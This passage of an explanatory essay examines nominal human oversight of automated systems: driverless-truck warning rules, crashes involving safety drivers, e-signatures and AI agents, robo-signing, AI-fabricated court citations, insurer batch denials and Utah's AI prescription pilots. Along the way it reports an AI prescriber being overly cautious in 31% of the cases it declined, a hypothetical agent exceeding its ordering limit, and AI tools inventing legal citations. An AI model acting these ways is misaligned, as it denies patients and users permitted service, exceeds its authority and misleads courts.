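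Other objections concerned the design of the studies. Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so motorists might have been reacting to the truck and not to the beacon. Aurora had tested its beacons for only about 64 minutes in total. In both studies, a human apparently switched on the lights, which left open whether an automated system would do so promptly. On this evidence, the companies had requested a broad exemption that would cover every operator of driverless trucks nationwide and allow beacons in "any configuration of similar effectiveness".

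Supporters had argued that beacons would spare people a dangerous walk beside moving traffic. FMCSA agreed that this was promising but gave it no weight because, except during tests of the beacons, the trucks covered by the request would have no driver aboard to protect.

On a straight road, the triangle rule was probably a barrier, meaning that its purpose did not require a human. On a blind bend, the driver had to judge where approaching traffic would first need a warning and walk there to place the triangles, and in 2024 nobody had shown that a light on the cab could replace this. The rule's defenders and critics were therefore both partly right. It is often hard to tell whether a rule is a barrier, because the answer may depend on an experiment that nobody has run.

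Aurora sued in January 2025, calling the refusal "arbitrary" and "capricious", according to SlashGear's *This Obscure Law Could Slow Autonomous Trucking To A Crawl*. Those are standard grounds for asking an American court to overturn an agency's decision. Meanwhile, Aurora found a way to comply. In a statement carried by Land Line, a trucking magazine, it said its trucks were often about ten minutes apart, so one with a human aboard could often reach a stranded driverless truck and set out the triangles. That left almost no margin under a ten-minute limit. Driverless trucks could therefore still operate, but only within reach of a human, which is manageable on one busy route but expensive across a continent.

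No court decided whether the refusal was lawful. In October 2025 FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver, and Aurora agreed to drop its case. The waiver also covered any other carrier with Level 4 trucks that notified the agency and made the required certifications, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025). Ten months earlier, FMCSA had objected to an industry-wide exemption. The waiver was close to one, but it was short-term and required reports on how the beacons performed.

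FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the notice of Aurora's application for a five-year exemption, reports that 34 of Aurora's trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles under the waiver between October 2025 and January 2026. Their beacons were on for nearly ten hours in total and had no faults. There were no collisions while a truck was stopped and using them.

The mileage reveals little about the beacons, which matter only when a truck has stopped. Ten hours is much more than 64 minutes, and it is useful evidence that the equipment works, but weak evidence about safety. Few motorists run into stopped trucks, so one would expect no collisions in ten hours with triangles either, and quite possibly with hazard lights alone. Aurora also resubmitted the two 2022 studies that FMCSA had already found inadequate.

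FMCSA nevertheless granted the exemption, which runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) describes how much tighter the conditions had become since the 2023 request. The beacons must meet set brightness levels, sit at designated points on the cab and have a backup power source. They must come on within five minutes, half the time allowed for a human to place triangles. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials, and operators must file annual reports and tell the agency about certain accidents within five days.

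Several of these conditions respond directly to the objections of 2024. The objection about bends and hills is harder to match with a condition, and critics raised it again. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents independent truckers, argued that the evidence still did not cover enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. FMCSA concluded that the studies and test data, together with the new controls, were enough. It also emphasised that nobody would have to step into traffic with a triangle. It had set that benefit aside before, but counting it now is more consistent than it seems, because the new application covered Level 4 trucks even when a human driver was present.

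The exemption came three years and seven months after the request was published, and it covers one task that a person can do in a few minutes. The rule itself has not changed. Aurora, which had 109 trucks in April 2026 and expects to run thousands within five years, will need a renewal or an amended rule by 2031.

### A human behind the wheel

Nominal oversight arises in vehicles that still have a person in the driver's seat, and what the law expects of that person depends on the vehicle. A safety driver is an employee who monitors a test vehicle that its developer hopes will eventually operate without a driver. A motorist using supervised driver assistance is still the driver, and the software helps with steering and speed. Neither vehicle is driverless, although the marketing of driver assistance has sometimes blurred the difference.

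In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

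Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

M.C. Elish, one of the two researchers behind the phrase "liability sponge", also calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Here, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company that built it.

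The Uber case fits this description in part. The only person convicted was the operator, Vasquez, who had no say in the braking, the software or the size of the crew. But the safety board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. On a strict reading, this wasn't nominal oversight, because Vasquez could have changed the outcome. A more generous reading depends on whether a company can reasonably expect someone to stay alert, alone, through hours in which the car almost never needs them. Experiments on human monitoring, which a later section covers, suggest that few people can. If so, the design of the job was at fault, as well as Vasquez's use of the phone.

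A civil court can divide the blame, which the criminal case against Vasquez could not do. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver accepted some of the blame, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

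Under the verdict, the human was still the driver, not Autopilot, and bore two-thirds of the responsibility. But the jury rejected the argument that a human's duty to supervise relieves the manufacturer of all responsibility. This gives companies a stronger reason to design for inattentive drivers than the Uber prosecution did.

Drivers who blame the software do not always deserve sympathy. In the summer of 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver's defence, quoted in TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'*, was that the software had been in charge. The police answered that driver assistance does not replace the driver. They were right on the law, since the system requires constant human supervision.

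The driver's complaint had some merit. 凤凰网's *特斯拉超速被交警拦下开罚单 司机坚称自己无辜* (2026), a Chinese report on the case, notes that Tesla had replaced the setting that let drivers choose their own margin over the speed limit with fixed modes, one of which, "Mad Max", is designed to exceed the limit. Tesla thus reduced the driver's control over speed while leaving the driver responsible for it. Even so, the driver could have exercised real oversight, because the speed was on the screen, the brake pedal worked, and there was plenty of time to slow down. In the crash that killed Herzberg, the safety driver had only a few seconds to react after a long uneventful stretch.

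Driverless services have humans in the background too. Remote assistants can give advice when a car cannot determine how to proceed, but they do not normally steer it, and each may deal with many cars in a shift. California's legislature did not choose to punish them in place of a driver, though they are the nearest humans to the event. An officer who stops a driverless car may talk to its remote operator, but the notice goes to the manufacturer.

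## Signatures and sworn statements

When a car has no driver, California sends its notices to the manufacturer. Contract law had solved a similar problem for signatures a quarter of a century earlier, when businesses wanted their computers to place orders unsupervised. That solution works well for AI agents, but it covers only one function of a signature, which is to tie an act to a person. Signing also makes people pause before they commit. On many documents, the signer also vouches that they know something or have checked it, and a statute can't make that true if nobody checked.

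The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the standard account of such formalities in "Consideration and Form", a 1941 article about why courts enforce some promises and not others. As CALI's online casebook *Bargain or Gift?* summarises it, a formality has an evidentiary function, because it leaves proof of the agreement, a cautionary function, because it discourages rash promises, and a channelling function, because a recognised form gives people a simple way to show that they intend to be bound. Fuller noted that the evidence could come from a written document, witnesses or a notary's certificate. A server log can also provide it, and is often better evidence of who ordered what than a handwritten signature.

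Fuller's list omits vouching, probably because he was writing about promises. Anyone can promise to pay $500 without knowing any particular fact, but someone who swears that a borrower has missed four payments is claiming to know that they did.

### Contracts that no human reads

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code), a contract does not fail merely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, so long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person who is to be bound. An electronic agent is a program that acts without a human reviewing what it does at the time, so the term covers both a stock-control system from 1999 and an AI agent. The program does not sign in its own right, because the Act defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts intending to sign, and "person"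 includes companies.

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act lets two electronic agents make a contract even if no individual knows about it. Under its official comments, the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine, and the program is a tool whose owner is responsible for the results. The act's drafters also foresaw software that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such software arrived.

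The UN's trade-law commission addressed the same question in 2024 with AI in mind. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide, has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on who is responsible for an automated output. If they haven't, the output is attributed to whoever used the system to produce it, and that person cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. To identify the user, a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. This is a useful addition to the American rules because a technology company often runs the agent that a shopper uses, and the guide distinguishes running the platform from using it.

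European Union law distinguishes electronic signatures from electronic seals, while American law combines the two. Under the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, only a natural person can create a signature, and a company creates a seal instead. The strongest grade of signature has the legal effect of a handwritten one, while the strongest grade of seal creates a presumption that the document came from the company and hasn't been altered since. A seal is no evidence that a human read the document, so a company can let software seal ten thousand invoices overnight without misleading anyone. If a rule needs only proof of origin, a seal should be enough. If it requires a human's signature, the auditor should ask what purpose the human's involvement serves.

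### An agent that orders too much

Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to reorder at most ten cases of coffee, and the agent orders a hundred from a wholesaler's website. If an employee had done this, lawyers would ask whether the employee had authority to buy that much, or appeared to the wholesaler to have it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) treats the agent as the owner's tool, so that question largely doesn't arise. The wholesaler never saw the ten-case limit and can probably hold the owner to the order.

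The owner might look for help in UETA's rules on errors. If the two sides had agreed on a procedure for catching mistakes, and only the owner followed it, the owner could cancel an order that the procedure would have caught. Another rule helps an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, for example by typing 100 instead of 10 into a website that offers no chance to correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a 2026 analysis of shopping agents, suggests that this rule also lets users cancel purchases that their agents make, but the text does not seem to go that far. It covers a human's error in dealing with another person's agent, and this owner gave the right number to their own agent.

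That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. When only one party to a contract was mistaken, American courts generally release that party only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Even then, they generally do not release a party that had taken on the risk of the mistake. A court could well decide that people who use software to make purchases have taken on the risk of what it buys.

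UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule that suits the case better. The wholesaler could not rely on the order if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. If the café had bought ten cases a month for three years, the wholesaler should have queried an order for a hundred. If the café were a new customer, the order would look like a large café's normal one, and the owner would have to pay. The words "should have known" matter because the wholesaler may be using software too. If only the wholesaler's actual knowledge counted, it would benefit from keeping humans away from the order book.

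The owner might also claim against the company that provides the agent, although its terms probably disclaim responsibility. Businesses can settle much of this in advance, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for the purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). The result may be hard on the café, but there is no loophole, because the law always assigns the loss to someone.

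### The lost pause

In a 2021 case about Uber's terms of service, the highest court in Massachusetts observed that clicking a button does not convey the same "solemnity" as signing a paper document, according to *Challenging Electronic Assent*, NCLC's guide for consumer lawyers. When an AI agent clicks the button, the person loses even the brief pause before clicking. UETA excludes wills, where losing that pause would matter far more than in an order for coffee.

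Companies that offer shopping agents have restored some of the pause before a purchase with confirmation prompts and spending limits. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes this partly to UETA's error rule, which a company cannot contract out of. Prompts work best when they are rare, because someone who has approved forty purchases today will probably approve the next one without reading it.

The law could instead require the pause when a person hands over authority. Powers of attorney already work roughly this way, since many require witnesses or a notary, while the everyday acts done under them do not. A similar requirement might be reasonable for a user who gives an agent access to a bank account. But thinking hard about a general authority is a poor substitute for thinking, months later, about whether to guarantee a brother's debts. It therefore makes sense to keep requiring a person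 to sign guarantees and mortgages.

### A foreclosure document every minute

A lender that wants to take a home through an American court has to prove the debt. Lenders commonly did this with an affidavit, in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the borrower's records. When foreclosures surged after the 2008 financial crisis, lenders had a few employees sign affidavits in bulk. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute. He had not read most of what he swore to, and the notaries who certified his oath had often not seen him sign. At DocX, a company that processed mortgage documents, workers signed in one another's names.

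The press called this robo-signing, although people did the signing. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states in September 2010. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over false affidavits and other abuses. The settlement required signers to review the records and prohibited pay incentives that rewarded speed over care.

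The banks replied that most of the borrowers had stopped paying. This was probably true, and it helps explain why the practice lasted so long, since skipping a check has no visible consequence when the answer is nearly always right. Many homeowners also never contested their cases, so nobody tested the affidavits until a few homeowners' lawyers questioned Stephan under oath.

An AI agent could compare every affidavit with the loan records, which Stephan did not do. This could give lenders better evidence, but if they kept the old wording, each affidavit would still falsely state that a human personally knew the facts.

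### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every court filing. Whoever presents the filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known case of AI-invented citations, Peter LoDuca signed papers that a colleague had researched with ChatGPT. LoDuca had not read the cases they cited, several of which did not exist. In June 2023 a New York judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

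Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The software developer Willison responded to the database in a 2025 piece, also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*. He recalls having hoped that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, and calls that hope naive.

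The pace has slowed this year, from 462 decisions in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The 2026 decisions and the 712 from last December add up to only 2,102, which suggests that Charlotin has since added some 230 older cases. Recent quarters may grow in the same way, which would make the slowdown smaller.

Most penalties are small. Of the fifty latest decisions Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves, who usually received a warning. Eighteen involved lawyers, and half of those carried a monetary penalty, with a median of $2,500. The same list includes a Georgia murder case in which the state's supreme court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out the trial court's order.

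Courts have punished the worst offenders more heavily. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, having already ended a case over his false citations. A Canadian disciplinary case in June cost a lawyer $31,150, which is a national record according to an expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

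It is doubtful that any of this makes lawyers check their citations. Lawyers in two disputes did not open the cases they cited, even though they knew a court was watching. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the other side complained of fabricated quotations. The next day, the lawyer responsible filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) reports that lawyers for an anti-pornography group replaced a brief containing invented cases with one that contained more of them.

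Charlotin credits this year's decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks the problem is minor given how many cases courts handle. If he is right about the cause, lawyers are getting fewer invented citations from AI, but may be reading no more carefully than before. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, such as the false account of real cases in *Leiske*.

Sanctions probably do more by encouraging the other side to check what was filed. The $39,000 sanction in New York went to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, so they were paid for looking up the cases. Few homeowners in the robo-signing affair had a lawyer to check the affidavits.

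Software can also do part of the work. Confirming that a case exists is a simple lookup, and Charlotin has built a tool for it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one American state now requires verification that the authorities cited in filings exist. Judging whether a case supports the argument is harder. A capable agent might do it better than a tired lawyer, but Rule 11 would still require a lawyer to answer for the result. The lawyer could sign honestly if testing how well the agent checks counts as a reasonable inquiry, but courts have not settled whether it does. The same difficulty arises with professional seals and approvals, which also carry a claim of expertise.

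### The presidential autopen

The US Constitution provides that if the president approves a bill, "he shall sign it". In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the president need not sign by hand. At common law, a person signs a document if someone else writes their name at their direction, so a subordinate could apply the president's signature with an autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. But the office said the president could not delegate the decision to approve the bill. Barack Obama relied on this advice in May 2011, when he was in France and had an extension of surveillance powers signed by autopen in Washington.

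Joe Biden's clemency decisions are a harder case. Biden said in July 2025 that he had made every decision himself. *The New York Times* reported that for some large groups he had approved the criteria rather than each name, and that his staff ran the final documents through the autopen. Donald Trump ordered an investigation and in November 2025 declared that documents Biden had signed by autopen had no effect. A president probably cannot cancel a predecessor's pardons this way, partly because the Constitution does not require a pardon to be signed.

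Examining the signature could not settle the dispute, because an autopen makes the same strokes whether the president approved every name, approved a rule or approved nothing. An AI agent would make the problem worse, since it can choose the names as well as sign the documents. If a president tells an agent to commute the sentence of everyone convicted of a certain offence before a certain date, the president has made the decision and the agent only has to find the files. If the president tells it to pick the deserving cases, the agent is deciding. A dated record of what the president approved would be far better evidence of who decided than any signature, whether made by machine or by hand.

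### Declarations under penalty of perjury

Federal law lets people replace a sworn affidavit with a written declaration that they sign as true "under penalty of perjury". Many government forms use similar wording. An AI agent filling in an application for benefits could apply the user's electronic signature to such a declaration.

The electronic-signature statutes help less here than they did with the coffee. They can attribute the signature to the user, because a signature is an act. But the declaration also reports what the user believes, and a user who has not seen the form has no belief about it. E-SIGN leaves other legal requirements in place, and where the law demands an oath, E-SIGN requires the electronic signature of the person authorised to perform that act. An agency might therefore reject the application as unsigned in substance, which could block an accurate application. Or it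 might accept the form, find an error later and struggle to show that the user lied, since federal perjury requires a wilful statement that the person does not believe. California narrows that gap by treating an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true like one they know to be false. More generally, liability for an agent's false statements depends on the law of knowledge and intent.

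American tax practice already separates applying a signature from vouching for the contents. When an accountant files a return electronically, the taxpayer can sign a form that authorises the accountant to enter a PIN as the taxpayer's signature. On the same form, the taxpayer declares under penalties of perjury that they have examined the return. An AI agent could enter the PIN, but the taxpayer must still examine the return themselves, and this safeguard will do little if they tap "confirm" without reading it.

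The law could stop requiring personal belief for facts that are in records. Since 2017, the federal rules of evidence have let a qualified person certify that an electronic process produces accurate results, and courts can then accept its output as authentic without a witness to introduce each record. A lender could certify its checking system in a similar way, and unlike Stephan's affidavits, the certificate would be true. This would not work for an applicant who has to state whether they live with a partner, because there may be no record of the answer and the agent has to ask.

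## Sign-off by a licensed professional

A doctor who signs a prescription vouches for it, as a lawyer does for a court filing. The licence gives people more reason to trust the signature, because the doctor has passed exams and worked for years under supervision. Licence holders owe a duty to the public as well as to whoever pays them, and a regulator can bar them from practising if they neglect it.

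In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. Prosecutors found no evidence of a crime, but Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers. One of them, Jack Gillum, had put his seal on the structural drawings and left the details to the other engineer. A state court held that Gillum could not delegate the responsibility that came with the seal.

AI models have been passing bar and medical licensing exams since 2023, so exam results alone no longer justify licensing only humans. But examiners ask a few hundred questions and infer wider competence from the answers, reasonably assuming that a person who can work out a dose on paper will also notice when the patient in the room looks grey. That assumption may not hold for software. Striking off is also a weaker sanction for an AI agent, because a regulator can bar the agent from practice but only the company that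 runs it would feel the loss.

### Being in charge of the work

Engineering regulators have long known that some engineers will take money to sign work they didn't supervise. In most American states, engineers may seal only plans prepared under their "responsible charge", which usually means direct control and personal supervision. Under California's rules, the engineer must be able to answer questions about the materials, the method of analysis and the cost of alternatives, in enough detail to show that they made the decisions and knew enough to make them.

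Suppose an AI agent designs the steel frame of a warehouse after trying forty thousand layouts. An engineer could recalculate the loads on the chosen frame and be confident that it will stand, without knowing why the agent rejected the others. On a strict reading, she still cannot seal the plans, because she did not make the decision. This restriction matters because builders change designs on site, and an engineer who never understood the design is badly placed to judge a change. In Kansas City, the walkways fell because of a late change to the rods that held them up.

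American lawyers work under a looser test. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, lawyers who use non-lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that "the person's conduct" fits the lawyer's own obligations. The wording assumes a human assistant. In 2024 the association applied the same standard to generative AI, advising that how much lawyers should check depends on the tool and the task.

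The engineer's test applies to each set of plans, while the lawyer's applies to the arrangements for supervision. A lawyer could plausibly supervise an agent that sends five thousand debt letters by testing it first and then checking a sample, but an engineer could not be in responsible charge of five thousand buildings that way.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims whose diagnosis was not on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that test or procedure. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and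 one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the patients. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, though such a record would normally require a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

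Cigna had previously paid many small claims without question, because processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as the claim itself. Requiring a doctor's review had therefore limited refusals, whether or not legislators intended it to. Batch signing removed that limit, although doctors still signed the refusals. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million.

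Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and said the system sped up payment for routine tests and never denied anyone care, since patients had already had the treatment. Alan Muney, who developed the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Many of the refusals may well have been correct, but the doctor's signature didn't help identify them because it was also on the mistaken ones. The oversight was nominal, and this happened without AI, in a system that needed only a list and a button.

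In a class action in California, patients argue that their Cigna plans promised a decision by a medical director. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025. A month earlier, a judge in Minnesota had allowed contract claims against UnitedHealth, which had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The patients there allege that the insurer relied on an algorithm to cut short their post-hospital care. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true. Both cases depend heavily on the promises in the insurers' documents, and an insurer can remove such promises unless a statute requires a human to make the decision.

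### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is one such law. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances. California already reserved these refusals to licensed professionals, so the important addition is the description of the review, which someone signing fifty refusals in ten seconds would clearly violate.

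The Act might still allow a subtler practice, in which an AI agent reads the file, writes a half-page summary recommending refusal, and passes it to a doctor who agrees after forty seconds. The doctor has considered something, and the Act sets no minimum time. Arizona's stricter 2025 law requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Nebraska only forbids insurers from making AI the sole basis of a refusal, so an insurer could argue that a doctor's click supplies a second basis.

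As written, the California and Arizona laws therefore require a real review. But unless regulators inspect its records, an insurer could supply only a licensed professional's name, because the patient receives the same letter either way. Such records can exist. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared, and a regulator could ask for it.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

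Utah, by contrast, is openly removing the human from this step. American law generally lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared it. Congress had not changed the law by July 2026, when Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal rules still did not allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah had nevertheless waived the requirements, and the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

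A 2024 statute lets Utah suspend particular state rules for one company while officials collect evidence. The first medical agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label and a national record of prescriptions. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and passes difficult cases to a doctor.

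Each prescription still carries a doctor's name. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this means that "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". The agreement weakens that claim, because the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor who takes part "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. A patient can still sue, but the regulator has given up its main power over the named doctor. As worded, the promise does not seem to cover a doctor who reviews a case, so a doctor who checks carelessly could face a greater risk of discipline than one who never checks. The state can still end the pilot at any time, which gives it power over the company much like California's power over Waymo's permit.

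Patients have better protection on compensation. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, according to Medical Economics (2026), and the agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact. Yet the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. In May 2026, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure against it or self-insure.

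Two more companies have joined Doctronic in prescribing. Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs under conditions that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has summarised. Nolla Health, which launched in September 2026, goes further by having its AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of the Nolla pilot and gives its end date as 5 October 2027.

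| Pilot | What the AI may prescribe | Doctors check before issue | Doctors check after issue | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 drugs | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | New topical acne treatments | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | Weekly sample |

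All of this depends on a waiver of state law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal requirements. She questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe. The FDA appears willing not to intervene in Utah, but that does not settle either question, and a later administration could take a different view.

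### What the agreement rates show

Doctronic has published the most data. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases, a generous measure because it requires only one doctor's approval. Reviewers also thought the AI was "overly cautious" in 31% of the cases it had declined to renew and passed to a doctor.

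Legion has to reach more than 98% agreement in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short, although the two companies may count agreement differently. Doctors also disagree with one another, so 91% means little without a measure of how often two doctors agree on the same refill. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* now says companies should publish that comparison.

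Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews behind these figures, and the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users.

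The stages are too small to detect rare errors. If doctors check 250 renewals and find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 checks with no dangerous mistakes, it could still be up to 0.24%, or 240 dangerous renewals per 100,000. Later sampling would add evidence, but patients would already have the drugs by then.

Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal in advance. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and the state must make a new decision for it to continue beyond that.

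### Whether a refill needs a doctor

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and called for its immediate suspension in an April 2026 letter. The board argued that every refill is a new clinical decision, in which a doctor may adjust the dose, spot a side effect or realise that the drug has stopped working. Without that reassessment, patients can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

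The American College of Physicians (2026) made the fullest case for the profession. It pointed out that a refill request may reveal a worsening illness. The AI could agree with doctors in most cases and still miss the few that matter, or perform worse for particular groups of patients. The college also warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. If the reviewing doctors have this bias, they will agree with the AI too often, and the agreement rate will overstate the system's safety.

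The argument for access is that the board is defending a standard of care that many patients never receive. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to the policy memorandum, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Even for people who have a doctor, a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on a dispensing record. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and can't get an appointment may stop taking them, and researchers have linked failure to take medicines to roughly 125,000 American deaths a year. An AI that asks every patient about side effects, at any hour and in their own language, could be more careful than the review it replaces.

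The state's description of ordinary refills is plausible, although the state admits in its memorandum that national data on how closely clinicians review them are limited. It also concedes the doctors' best point, that a patient's history matters most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers. Its main answer is that the list leaves out drugs that need routine blood tests. The state also had flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, removed after board members raised concerns.

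The figure of 125,000 deaths overstates what faster renewals could achieve. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, and that share includes people who cannot afford the drug. The access argument depends on the pilot reaching people who would otherwise go without, and the state has not yet produced evidence that it does.

Utah refused to suspend the pilot. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That defends the first stage, but the doctors object mainly to the later ones. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

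### Law firms that run on AI

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, licensed an AI-based law firm without suspending the profession's rules. The firm, Garfield.Law, helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. It handles claims of up to £10,000 (Global Legal Post, *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*) and charges £2 for a letter (New Law Journal, *AI law firm gets regulatory approval*, 2025). Few solicitors could profitably chase a £600 invoice, so the realistic alternative for many of its clients is to write off the debt.

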